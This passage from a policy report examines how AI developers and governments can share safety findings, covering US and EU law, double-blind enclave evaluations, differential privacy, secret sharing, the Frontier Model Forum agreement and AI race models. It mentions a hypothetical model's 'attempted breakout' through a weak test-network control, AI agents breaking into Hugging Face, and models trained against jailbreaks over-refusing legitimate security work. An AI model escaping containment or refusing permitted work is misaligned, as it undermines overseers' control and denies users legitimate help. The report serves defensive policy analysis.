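These figures are strong evidence that legal protection isn't enough, but much weaker evidence about whether it is necessary. The Act also protects companies that share by other means, such as through an industry group, and the inspector general did not count that sharing. A count of indicators also gives a worthless internet address the same weight as a warning that stops an attack. The inspector general asked 135 participants for their views and received ten replies, all from private entities. The non-federal participants it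 interviewed found the service useful, but those who found it useless may have been less likely to reply.

The six-week lapse in the autumn of 2025 would be a better test of whether the protections are needed, because they disappeared while most other things stayed the same. If sharing hardly fell during the lapse, companies may care less about the law than their lobbyists suggest. They may also have expected Congress to restore it.

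Part of the problem is that the Act removes a deterrent to sharing without adding an incentive. A company that supplies nothing can still receive agencies' warnings, and the Act gives agencies no authority to require anything in return. Agencies therefore can't threaten to withhold warnings, and that kind of threat seems to keep intelligence partners honest and generous. A law like this would answer the objection Calder's lawyers have to sharing, but a manager could still ask what Calder would gain by sharing.

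### Infrastructure, joint research and the EU

An older American law, the Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002, is stricter in some respects. It covers non-public information about the security of systems such as power grids and water supplies, when a company volunteers it to the Department of Homeland Security and asks for protection. Nobody may use a good-faith submission directly in a civil lawsuit without the company's written consent, and an official who knowingly discloses it without authorisation can go to prison for up to a year. The 2015 Act has no equivalent of either rule. The 2002 Act does allow use in criminal investigations and disclosure to Congress. Calder's one-page warning to power companies might qualify for protection, but a report on a model that no infrastructure operator uses probably wouldn't.

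Congress has also limited what agencies may do with reports that companies are required to make. A 2022 law requires certain infrastructure companies to report cyber incidents and ransom payments. The U.S. Code's *Information shared with or provided to the Federal Government* restricts the government's use of those reports with a "solely for" clause much like the one in the 2015 Act.

Calder could also use a cooperative research and development agreement, a contract under which a federal laboratory and a company work together. By statute, the laboratory may not disclose trade secrets or confidential commercial information that the company supplies, and it may keep certain results of the joint work confidential for up to five years. These protections suit an evaluation better than the 2015 Act does because they apply whether the test concerned hacking or biology. But the statute restricts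 disclosure but not use, so Calder would have to negotiate a contract term banning regulatory use.

In the European Union, Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and others who apply the law to respect the confidentiality of what they obtain, including trade secrets and source code. They may request only the data they strictly need and must delete it when they no longer need it. Article 78 protects a developer from leaks and competitors, but it doesn't stop the AI Office from using a report to regulate the developer, which is why the Office receives the report.

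Paragraph 5 lets the Commission and member states exchange confidential information with regulators in countries outside the Union if both sides have an arrangement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. The company that supplied the information cannot veto the exchange. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) argues that the United States should use this route, because the AI Office may soon hold information that would help protect Americans. It also names the UK's AI Security Institute as a source of expertise. However, paragraph 5 refers to regulatory authorities, and neither the British institute nor CAISSI is a regulator in the ordinary sense. An agreement would have to settle whether they qualify or whether a regulator must receive the information for them.

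### The accountability objection

Laws that restrict the use of a report can shield a company that deserves punishment. Senator Patrick Leahy and open-government groups made this objection to the 2002 Act, fearing that companies would give embarrassing documents to the government to keep them secret. An AI developer could try the same. Calder, for example, could submit its near-miss log the day after the incident, hoping that no regulator could ever mention the weak control.

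Supporters reply that the law protects only the submitted copy. The original log stays on Calder's servers. A regulator with the power to demand documents can obtain it, and a court can order Calder to produce it. The 2015 Act supports this reading because it lets agencies use information they lawfully receive by another route, even if it duplicates a protected submission. It also preserves other legal duties to report and protection for whistle-blowers.

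The reply works well for courts and for regulators who already know that something happened. It works less well if the submission is the only sign of trouble, because nobody else would know to demand the log. An inspector who learned about the log from a colleague and then demanded the original would probably be using the submission in a forbidden way, though this would be hard to prove. The reply is weakest for the public. Public-records laws cover government files but not a private company's servers, so the submitted copy may be the only one a journalist can get.

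That loss matters because outsiders, including academics and employees of rival companies, asked many of the most useful questions about the breach after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Arnold and Llerena argue that holding such discussions in public improves investigation. They also note that companies that volunteer information attract more scrutiny than those that stay silent, which is an argument for some protection. Whether a shield harms the public depends on what the company would have done without it. If Calder would have kept the log to itself, the public loses nothing when the government receives a protected copy, and hospitals or other developers may gain. But the shield helps only Calder if the company would have had to publish or report the log anyway.

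A legislature drafting such a law can protect information that a company could lawfully have kept secret. Protection makes much less sense for facts the company already has a duty to disclose. Audited summaries of what agencies have received, with company names removed, would restore some of the lost scrutiny without exposing individual submissions.

### When sharing triggers a duty to report

Legislators would also have to follow the Frontier Model Forum's advice to keep voluntary sharing separate from mandatory reporting. A law can easily link the two by accident.

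Suppose a law gives a developer a fixed number of days to report an incident after discovering it. In a memo to Wexley, Calder calls its near miss an "attempted breakout". The regulator later reads the memo and argues that the reporting period began the day Calder wrote it. Calder's lawyers will then want to review every message to Wexley, and engineers will choose vaguer words or wait until the investigation is over. Wexley gets the warning later and learns less from it. A law that treated telling any outsider as proof that an event was serious would be worse, since Calder could avoid the duty to report by telling nobody.

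The 2015 Act avoids most of this. It creates no duty to share an indicator, and no duty to warn others or act after receiving one, so Wexley would not take on a new obligation under the Act by opening Calder's email. It also leaves reporting duties under other laws unchanged. An AI statute could say in one sentence that sharing a finding neither creates a duty to report it nor removes one. If the statute did not preserve existing duties, a developer that had to report a serious incident could tell a friendly competitor and claim to have dealt with the matter.

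## Technical ways to share a result without handing over the data

Caveats, assurances and statutes all try to control a recipient that already has the information. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) describes the copy problem, which is that whoever holds a copy can use it for anything. The originator can only object or sue afterwards. Once Calder's government has the near-miss log, nothing in the file stops a prosecutor from reading it.

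The copy problem is worse when one fact is hard to separate from others. A driver's licence proves that its holder is old enough to enter a bar, but it also shows the holder's name and address, and the birth date would prove nothing if it were cut out of the card. Calder's evaluation report has the same drawback, because the tests that would convince officials are what Calder wants to hide. The traditional solution is to show everything to a trusted third party, but somebody then has to monitor that party.

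Cryptographers and chip makers have found ways to answer an agreed question about data without giving anyone a copy of it. Calder could use these methods to share only the answer.

### Structured transparency

Trask, Bluemke and colleagues call this aim structured transparency. A system achieves it by enforcing a prior decision about who may know what, when they may know it, and what they may do with the knowledge. A bomb-sniffing dog is a simple example, because it can show whether a bag contains a bomb without revealing what else is in it. They divide the problem into five parts and illustrate each with the example of a mailed letter.

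| Part | What it guarantees | In a letter | In a test of Calder's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input privacy | Whoever processes the information can't read it | The envelope | Nobody sees the other side's questions or model |
| Output privacy | The recipient can't work out the inputs from the result | Leaving private details out of the text | The score doesn't reveal individual questions |
| Input verification | The information comes from the right source | The signature | The model is the one Calder sells |
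| Output verification | The processing was correct | The wax seal | The score really comes from this test and this model |
| Flow governance | Nobody can change the arrangement alone | A safe that only the recipient can open | Both sides must approve every run |

Privacy and verification usually conflict because the easiest way to check a result is to look at the data. The available tools reduce this conflict to different degrees, and none provides all five guarantees.

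### A secret test meets a secret model

Outside evaluators have reason to hide their questions, because a model's score no longer means much if the developer has trained it on those questions, even by accident. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found strong evidence of such leaks for about half of the 31 models it examined. The developer won't hand over the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, because anyone who has them can run it.

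A secure enclave is a sealed part of a processor that encrypts everything in its memory, so that even the computer's owner can't read it. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip for signing messages. In a process called attestation, the chip calculates a fingerprint of the enclave's software when the enclave starts, then signs the fingerprint with this key. Anyone can check the signature against the manufacturer's certificates and compare the fingerprint with that of the software they expected.

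*Double Blind Evals* sets out how a test would work:

1. The evaluator or the developer rents the enclave. This gives it the power to switch the enclave off, but no other privilege.
2. Each side checks the signed fingerprint.
3. If their programs have to fit together closely, each side gives the other a mock version of its model or test to practise on.
4. Each side uploads its code and its secret over an encrypted connection.
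5. Each side reviews the other's code. Either may black out passages, provided those passages use only functions from an approved list that can't send data out.
6. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the test, sends the result to whichever party they chose, and shuts down.

This stops the evaluator from keeping the model and the developer from keeping the questions. Both sides must still trust that the chip's manufacturer and the cloud company won't collude against them, and that the software has no serious flaw. Attackers have also got past earlier generations of enclaves, for example through side channels, which are clues such as how long a calculation takes.

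### The enclave trials

OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, tried the method in 2024 with staff from UK AISI and Anthropic. GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for an Anthropic model, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for a confidential test. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) reports that the whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on the same call. Moving the data, running the test and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds, about 4% of the total. People spent the rest of the time writing, reviewing and approving the code.

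The first trial with real secrets followed in 2026, and Google DeepMind announced it on 27 August in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). AVERI, an American research institute that audits AI, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller models, on prompts from the industry consortium MLCommons that no model had ever processed. The prompts were meant to elicit help with weapons, cyberattacks, violent crime and self-harm, among other things. Singapore's AI safety institute then ran its own private prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the weights, and Google DeepMind could see neither the prompts nor the model's responses.

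That assurance depended more on Google than the word "double-blind" suggests. Google owned the model, supplied the cloud and ran the service that verified the enclave's signature. Some of Google's code for running the model was proprietary, and removing it would have taken too much engineering, so AVERI knowingly accepted that it could not inspect everything. The 2024 trial, by contrast, ran on Microsoft's cloud, which belonged to neither side. But Google might not want its best weights on a rival's machines, even if the chip encrypts them well.

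The trial also used a single graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, would need at least thirteen such processors, and the traffic between them could reveal information about the model. *Double Blind Evals* gives no scores and no number of prompts, so it is evidence that two organisations can complete the procedure, but not that the procedure improves evaluations. It names legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck, as in 2024, and puts the loss of computing speed below 5%.

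Other users may help reduce that work. NIST, the US standards agency, is collaborating with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both developers and data owners. Google Cloud and MLCommons have opened a similar service for testing medical AI on patients' records, as Mitchell (2026) reports in *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests*.

### What a score gives away

AVERI's staff decrypted and graded the model's responses themselves, so they learned much more than a score. Calder's government could agree to a stricter arrangement. The government has a classified test of 200 four-option multiple-choice questions about attacks on industrial equipment, and Calder has an unreleased model. The enclave would compare the model's answers with the answer key and report only the number of correct answers to both sides.

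The model answers 124 of the 200 questions correctly, or 62%. A score from 0 to 200 carries at most log₂ 201 ≈ 7.7 bits, whereas a list of which questions the model got right could carry up to 200 bits. The government can still judge from the score roughly how dangerous the model is, which is the finding Calder was nervous about sharing. Calder also learns how hard the government's test is.

More runs reveal more, assuming that the model always gives the same answer to the same question.

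| Run | Number right | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Calder's model on all 200 questions | 124 | The model can answer 62% of them |
| The same model without question 17 | 123 | It answered question 17 correctly |
| Four dummy models that respond only to questions naming a certain controller, one always choosing A, the others always B, C or D | 3, 1, 0 and 2 | Six questions name that controller |

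The government could reconstruct the list of right and wrong answers in about 200 further runs by removing one question at a time. The dummy models would let Calder learn about the government's questions. Each question has exactly one right answer, so the four scores add up to the number of questions that mention the controller. Calder would learn that its government takes this piece of power-station equipment seriously, which may be part of what the government classified. Reviewing the code wouldn't expose the trick if Calder had trained the behaviour into the weights, because nobody else can inspect them.

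The simplest defence is to agree on the number of runs in advance and to refuse small variations on the same test. The enclave can also add random noise to the score. Differential privacy is a way of measuring how much protection the noise gives. Take two tests, *T* and *T′*, that differ in a single question. The published score is ε-differentially private if, for every set of possible results *S*,

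P(score on *T* is in *S*) ≤ e^ε × P(score on *T′* is in *S*)

A small ε means that the published score would look much the same if any one question were different. Changing one question changes the count by at most 1, so adding noise from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε is enough. At ε = 0.5, no result becomes more than 1.65 times as likely because of any one question, and the noise has a standard deviation of about 2.8 questions. The guarantee weakens with each run because the values of ε add up. After ten runs, the factor rises from 1.65 to e⁵, or about 148, which is hardly any protection. Noise of this size also does little to hide a pattern that runs through dozens of questions.

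The added noise can lead to a wrong decision even on the first run. If Calder has promised extra safeguards for any model that scores 60% or more, a model with a true score of 124 would come out below the 120 threshold about 7% of the time (½ × e⁻² ≈ 0.07) and would not get the safeguards it should have.

Secrecy also makes the score hard to dispute. Calder can't find any mistakes in the government's answer key. A few sample questions and a neutral examiner with clearance would help, but that would bring back a third party who sees the test. The government also may not notice if Calder submits a weaker model than the one it later sells. The enclave could record a fingerprint of the weights, but somebody would then have to check that Calder's customers get a model with the same fingerprint.

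### Splitting a secret into pieces

In secure multi-party computation, each party splits its data into random-looking pieces, the parties calculate with those pieces, and they combine only the pieces of the result. This method works without the special chip.

Say Calder, Wexley and a third developer, Orrin, want to know how many near misses they had in total this year, but none will reveal its own number. Calder had 7, Wexley 4 and Orrin 12. Each splits its number into three pieces that add up to that number if the hundreds are ignored. Calder's pieces are 31, 52 and 24, which add up to 107 and so count as 7. Each developer keeps one piece, sends one to each of the others, adds up the pieces it now holds and announces the sum.

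| | Piece for Calder | Piece for Wexley | Piece for Orrin |
|---|---|---|---|
| From Calder (7) | 31 | 52 | 24 |
| From Wexley (4) | 68 | 15 | 21 |
| From Orrin (12) | 90 | 47 | 75 |
| Sum without hundreds | 89 | 14 | 20 |

The three sums add up to 123. Dropping the hundred leaves 23, which is the correct total. Wexley has seen only 52 from Calder, and because Calder chose its pieces at random, Calder's count of near misses could be any number.

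If Wexley and Orrin cooperate, however, they can subtract their own 4 and 12 from 23 and find Calder's 7. No cryptography can prevent this, because they need only the total and their own numbers. The method also doesn't stop a developer from entering a false number, and the developer with the worst year has the most reason to do so.

Additions like these take little computation, but multiplications generally require the parties to exchange further messages. A large model performs billions of multiplications for every word it produces, so multi-party computation suits counts and comparisons better than testing models. Two developers could use it, for example, to find which jailbreaks they both have without showing each other the rest.

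*On Collaborative Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity Operations Between Allies* (Bogdanov, 2023) proposes using such tools to exchange warnings of cyberattacks, first between Estonia and partners such as the United States and eventually across NATO. Bogdanov works for Cybernetica, an Estonian company that develops the technology. The paper describes a pilot that allies could run but reports no results. It also notes that none of the large American cloud companies then offered a platform for this kind of computing across several clouds.

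### Labels that software enforces

Sometimes the recipient needs the document itself. Wexley, for example, can't repair its model with only a score. In such cases, software can at least control who opens the file.

American intelligence agencies have a technical standard for documents marked ORCON, which recipients may not pass on without the originator's consent. As ODNI's *ORCON Need-To-Know Access* explains, individual systems used to apply their own interpretations of the rules, so the same person could get a document in one place and not in another. The standard replaces these with a single set of instructions:

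1. The originator decides who may have the document and attaches this to the file in a form that software can read.
2. Each user's account lists attributes, such as the user's agency and clearance.
3. When someone asks for the file, the system compares the two lists and answers yes or no.

If the label on Calder's report named only the testing centre, the system would turn away a White House official without anyone having to remember Calder's conditions. A label works only on systems that enforce it, so newer formats also keep the file encrypted until the check succeeds. Virtru, a company that sells such software, says that NATO and the US Joint Chiefs of Staff are adopting a format developed under a Five Eyes communications board. *Convergence of NATO & CCEB DCS Standards* (Kille, 2026), from another supplier, also describes NATO and the Five Eyes as moving to controls within the data itself.

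These labels prevent careless forwarding and leave a record of who opened what. They depend on accurate user accounts, so an official who moves from the testing centre to the regulator must lose access that day. An authorised reader can still photograph or retype the text on the screen, or use it for a purpose Calder never agreed to.

### The nuclear classifier

Anthropic and the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, found a much simpler way to share a result. Anthropic wanted to detect users seeking help with nuclear weapons. The NNSA knew what to look for but could not reveal classified information, and Anthropic did not want to hand over its users' conversations.

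Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that NNSA staff had been attacking Claude models in a top-secret environment since April 2024 to see what they would reveal. After a year, the agency wrote a list of warning signs at a classification level that Anthropic's staff could read. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into harmful and harmless. To test it, the company generated artificial prompts from NNSA examples, more than 300 according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The NNSA checked the classifier's output, Anthropic adjusted the classifier, and they repeated the cycle.

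The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones and was right 96.2% of the time overall. Nearly three-quarters of the prompts must therefore have been harmful, leaving only about 80 harmless ones. With so few, the true rate of false alarms could still be nearly 4%. In real traffic, almost everyone asking about nuclear matters has an innocent reason, so even at a much lower rate, most flagged conversations would be harmless. Anthropic did find false alarms after deployment, when news from the Middle East led people to ask about nuclear weapons. A second program that reviewed several flagged conversations together recognised them as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running.

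The list of warning signs protected the NNSA's secrets as a tear line does. The artificial prompts protected the users, but they were tidier than real conversations, so the test missed the false alarms. The trial needed no special hardware, and it produced a working safeguard, which the enclave trials have not yet done.

Anthropic still has a copy of the list, and ending a contract would not by itself get it back. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) reports that the Energy Department, which includes the NNSA, began reviewing all its contracts with the company in March 2026, after President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology.

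### After the answer arrives

Calder's government now knows that the model scored 62%. It can use the number to warn hospitals, as agreed, or to justify an investigation, and by then the enclave has shut down. The tools can limit which data people see and which questions they ask of it, but they can't control what a recipient does with the answer, because the recipient can copy it.

A recipient that holds only a score has less to misuse than one that holds the full report. In the repeated game, this makes the gain from cheating, *g*, smaller, so a weaker threat is enough to deter it. The reduction is large for the near-miss log, whose most damaging contents are the engineers' messages, but it may be negligible when the recipient is a competitor. If Wexley's best model scores 40% on a similar test, Wexley can learn how far behind it is from the score of 62 alone.

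Calder should get the permitted uses in writing before the run, while it can still choose who receives the score or refuse to take part.

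## Sharing among competing AI developers

Wexley needs the text of the jailbreak, so Calder has to rely on Wexley's promise about how it will use that text. The largest developers have made each other such promises through the Frontier Model Forum's March 2025 agreement. Chris Meserole (2026), the Forum's executive director, told Congress in June 2026 that the Forum had six members, the same companies that took part in the pilot. None of them makes GLM-5.2 or DeepSeek V4-Pro, so a warning sent through the Forum does not reach the makers of those open-weight models.

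### Three categories and nine uses

*FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three kinds of information that the Forum's members may share: flaws in AI models, such as jailbreaks; threats, meaning who is trying to break into or manipulate the models and how; and "capabilities of concern", such as the ability to help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or to act autonomously.

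Calder's jailbreak and evaluation report fit easily into the Forum's categories, but its near-miss log does not, because incidents have no category of their own. Calder could share what the model tried to do as evidence of autonomy, but the weak control would still not fit, because it was in Calder's test network, not in the model. The gap is odd because the Forum argues that voluntary channels suit near misses better than mandatory reports do.

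In May 2026 the Frontier Model Forum published the nine uses that recipients may make of what they receive.

| Permitted use | What it covers | Could the originator see it happen? |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | Better defences against known attacks | Often, by trying the attack on the recipient's public model |
| Vulnerability assessments | Finding and fixing flaws in the recipient's own systems | Often, in the same way |
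| Model evaluations | Safety tests, including simulated attacks | Partly, if the recipient publishes its tests |
| Safety research | Research, and independent tests of capability and safety | Partly, if the recipient publishes the research |
| Safety guidance | Internal policies and compliance procedures | Partly, if the recipient publishes the policies |
| Threat detection | Recognising attackers and their methods | Rarely |
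| Monitoring systems | Spotting intruders, misuse and odd behaviour | Rarely |
| Incident response | Preparing plans for particular threats | Rarely, before an incident |
| Safe development of models | Training practices, including synthetic data for fine-tuning | Hardly ever |

The list limits purpose much better than the clause in the Japanese-Korean treaty, which doesn't state a purpose. It excludes pricing, marketing and lawsuits without mentioning them. But if Calder's jailbreak stops working on Wexley's model, Calder can tell only that Wexley has probably used it as agreed, not what else Wexley did with it.

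The wording also leaves unclear whether Wexley's weekly runs of the jailbreak against Calder's model are allowed. Vulnerability assessments are limited to an organisation's "own systems", which seems to rule the runs out, but model evaluations have no such limit, so Wexley could describe the runs as an evaluation. Wexley would break the rules under either heading if it used the results to choose which of Calder's customers to approach, but Calder would see at most the runs themselves.

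Six of the nine descriptions contain "solely", "only" or "limited to". The three without these words are safe development, safety research and safety guidance, and the first two come closest to ordinary product work. The Forum allows recipients to generate synthetic data (artificial training examples) and use it for fine-tuning "to address known safety gaps". Suppose Wexley takes 500 jailbreaks, generates 50,000 variations and trains its model to refuse them. The model will probably refuse some legitimate security work too, so Wexley adds examples of harmless requests it should answer. Customers find the model more helpful than before. Nobody could say which of the training examples were for safety, and Wexley can't remove their effects from the weights if Calder objects.

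Evaluation tasks are harder to share safely, because a good test of whether a model can hack is also good material for teaching it to hack. Calder could forbid training on the tasks and plant a few invented facts in them, such as the name of a server that does not exist. If Wexley's model later reproduces the name, somebody trained it on the file. Someone cheating deliberately would rewrite the tasks first, but the planted facts would still catch careless training, which may be more common in a company where the safety and product teams share data stores.

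### What the Forum does not publish

The Forum has described the agreement several times but does not appear to have published its text. Its descriptions leave open whether a recipient may show a finding to a contractor, whether the originator can name the permitted readers, who decides whether a member has broken the terms, and what the consequences are. The Forum initially restricted sharing to member firms, which limits onward sharing by the group as a whole but does not determine who inside Wexley reads Calder's jailbreak.

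According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Privacy Notice*, most of what members share is technical, but it can include user prompts, model outputs and online identifiers connected with suspected misuse. The Forum puts this personal data under confidentiality obligations meant to limit its use to safety and security, but will hand it over in response to a valid legal demand, including one from a government agency. The notice applies only to personal data, but a court order would probably cover the Forum's technical files too. A developer therefore can't count on keeping files from its regulator by sharing them through the Forum.

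Members can punish a member that breaks the agreement by no longer sharing anything with it, and the threat is strongest if they all stop together. The public descriptions do not show whether the agreement lets the wronged member tell the others about the breach.

The Forum has given a brief, positive account of the first year. In February 2026, it reported in *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* that members had shared information in all three categories and that this had supported their efforts to make models safer. By May, it was making the stronger claim that the sharing had "led to concrete safety and security improvements across member firms". The Forum also used the agreement to develop guidance and test datasets for dual-use prompts, which could serve a researcher or an attacker.

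It gives no example of a flaw that one member found and another repaired, and no count of items shared. An outsider can confirm little more than that the agreement exists and that six companies back it. The 2025 review of frontier safety frameworks could deduct marks for the words "aims to" because the promise containing them was public. Nobody can grade the Forum's agreement in the same way, though critics can start from the list of uses.

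The Forum could, without exposing anyone, publish counts like those for the government's indicator exchange, such as how many findings its members exchanged and how many members contributed at least one. It could also publish how many findings led to a repair. If one member contributes most of the findings and five mostly receive them, the agreement is in trouble, and at present only the Forum and its members would know.

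The Forum plans to extend a trial of the arrangement to other frontier AI companies. That would bring in more findings and defenders, but also more recipients whose track records are unknown. A new entrant would also need to know whether it gets the findings that members shared before it joined, which the public descriptions don't address.

### Antitrust

Competition law gives rival developers a reason to be wary of exchanging any information. In the United States, an agreement between competitors that unreasonably restrains trade is illegal, and an exchange of information can be evidence of such an agreement or restrain trade by itself. If one developer tells another when its next model comes out and what the model costs to run, both can charge more than if each had to guess.

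The Forum's only published assurance on this point is that its legal and technical infrastructure protects intellectual property and ensures antitrust compliance. It has not explained how. The members' lawyers helped define the agreement's scope, which helps with antitrust compliance because none of the three categories covers prices, costs or release dates. The list of permitted uses helps more, since a company that may use a finding only for safety can't lawfully plan its product line around it.

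The jailbreak is an easy case. Customers don't benefit from Wexley's model having a flaw that Calder knows about, and the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act exempts such exchanges from antitrust law if the jailbreak counts as a cyber threat indicator. The evaluation report is a harder case because it describes an unreleased product. The one-page version Calder wrote for hospitals and power companies would be safer to send.

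Agreeing on what to do with the information is much riskier than exchanging it. If Calder and Wexley agreed to delay any model that passed a certain threshold, they would be agreeing to hold back a product, and a good motive might not be a defence. It would be safer for each company to announce its own limit, or for a government to set one for both.

### Distillation

Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026), citing people familiar with the matter, reports that the three companies are also sharing information through the Forum to detect distillation by Chinese competitors. The Forum's founders may not have had this use in mind. Distillation means training a model on another model's answers. The companies' terms of service let customers read the answers but not train a rival model on them, so such distillation is itself a breach of a purpose limitation.

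There is a safety argument for this. A copy can gain a model's skills without its safeguards, and if the copier publishes the weights, anyone can use them. Faster copying also leaves defenders less than the roughly six months they would otherwise have to prepare for a new capability. Copying through false accounts also fits the Forum's category of unauthorised access.

The commercial argument is at least as strong, because a copy competes with the original and usually costs less. The companies would almost certainly object even to a competitor that copied every safeguard along with the skills, since their terms make no exception for careful competitors. Bloomberg describes the aim as stopping rivals from gaining an edge in the AI race, which also points to a commercial motive. Most likely, the companies are protecting their business, which also benefits safety.

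If "for safety and security purposes only" is broad enough to cover a campaign against cheaper competitors, Calder can rely less on the list of uses, because it can expect Wexley to read the phrase broadly in other cases too. The campaign also raises the antitrust problem again. Each company may close the accounts of a customer that breaks its terms, but if the three agreed to refuse a customer, they would come close to a boycott.

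All three companies in this collaboration gain when any of them detects a copier, and none gives up an advantage over the others by warning them. A developer does give up an advantage when it shares a better defence against jailbreaks, so the collaboration is not proof that rivals will share safety findings in general.

### Whether knowing a rival's strength makes a race worse

Some findings may be dangerous to share with a competitor even if the competitor obeys every restriction. The argument goes back to Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, who modelled several teams racing to build a powerful AI. It rests on these premises:

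1. Each team has a capability somewhere between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1.
2. Safety slows a team down. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins.
3. The winner's system works with probability *s*. Otherwise it causes a disaster for everyone.
4. A team values winning at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between them.
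5. Each team does what is best for itself given what the others do, and the teams can't make binding agreements.

Suppose Calder's capability exceeds Wexley's by *Δ* and both know it. If Calder chooses safety *s*, Wexley can win only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *Δ*, so winning is worth about *s* − *Δ* to it. Letting Calder win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). Wexley therefore holds back as long as

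*s* − *Δ* ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), or *s* ≤ *Δ*/*e*

Calder sets its safety at its lead divided by the level of enmity (*Δ*/*e*), up to a maximum of 1. At full enmity, a lead of 0.3 gives a 70% chance of disaster, and a lead of 0.05 gives 95%. When the companies know they are close, the leader risks being overtaken if it is careful.

If each company knows only its own capability, the incentive changes. A strong team will probably win anyway, so it can take precautions, and only weak teams gamble. A disaster then usually requires every team to be weak, which is less likely than two teams being close. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster for two teams:

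| Enmity (*e*) | Range of capability (*μ*) | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In the last row, openness is safer. When *μ* is small, cutting corners gains a team a lot compared with any difference in skill, so a team that doesn't know its rival's skill is tempted to cut them. A leader who learns that the rival is well behind can cut fewer corners, and low enmity makes the trailing team mind losing less. Small *μ* and low enmity both matter, since lower enmity alone does not reverse the order in the second row.

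The model assumes that the best score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, dropped that assumption and let luck play a part. If *k* is a team's capability minus its safety, team *i* beats team *j* with probability

e^(*mk*ᵢ) / (e^(*mk*ᵢ) + e^(*mk*ⱼ))

Here e is the mathematical constant, and *m* measures how decisive a small lead is. With a lead of 0.1, a team wins 52% of the time if *m* is 1, 65% if it is 6 and 95% if it is 30. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public knowledge is safer than private knowledge unless a small lead is highly decisive. In the case they plot, with fairly high enmity, private knowledge becomes safer at *m* = 6.

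The researchers illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. Soviet leaders exaggerated their arsenal, which led the US Air Force to estimate that the Soviet Union was far ahead. By 1961, when the Americans learned the truth, they had built 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The launch of Sputnik in 1957 illustrates the opposite danger, because a public demonstration by a close rival started the space race. These cases show that both mechanisms are plausible, but they do not test the model, because the researchers chose them to fit it.

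The race argument's most important premise for sharing is that safety work slows a team down. This is roughly true of long tests before release, but much less true of a fix that a competitor has already worked out. Sharing a jailbreak makes safety work easier for the recipient and reveals little about the capabilities of the sender's next model. The race argument is therefore an objection to competitors sharing evaluation scores, but hardly to their sharing flaws.

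The premise that teams can't make agreements is also too strong. *The IAEA Solution* models a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Knowing who is ahead then helps both sides see which of them should give up the technology and which should share its discoveries.

### OpenAI and Anthropic publish their figures

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published its pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), the company's chief scientist admitted that this gives competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but he judged the need for shared safety measures more urgent. He proposed that developers agree on limits on loss and not cross them until they could better understand and monitor their models.

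Outsiders pressed Anthropic to respond. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) called on Anthropic and other developers to publish too. Anthropic did so on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), where its chief science officer described the disclosure as "responding in kind". The exchange took twelve days and needed no contract or intermediary. It also had no use restrictions, since anyone may use a published figure for any purpose.

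Rivals learned less from the loss curves than one might expect. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the curves' shapes are comparable. Loss is also a poor guide to what a finished model can do. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost the same loss but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of a general capability index.

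That index reveals more because it puts both companies' models on one scale. Anthropic's charts include three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026. The Chinese outlet 机器之心 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that the last scores well above Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model. Another Anthropic founder disclosed that the company had trained most of the year's Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, the kind of figure Belfield had expected companies to withhold.

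The models give some reasons to worry about this. The companies are close competitors, and Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a race to be more decisive when its participants are confident of rapid progress. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) see a remarkable acceleration in OpenAI's curve. But both companies published to discuss slowing down, which the models rule out by assumption.

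It is too early to see the effect. Anthropic announced in late November that it would delay training its next model by six weeks, but the announcement came before it published its own figures, and it cited concerns about AI improving itself. Whether either company shortens its safety tests over the coming months would be better evidence. Even then, other competitors and customers will also be putting pressure on them to shorten tests, so it will be hard to tell how much a chart contributed.

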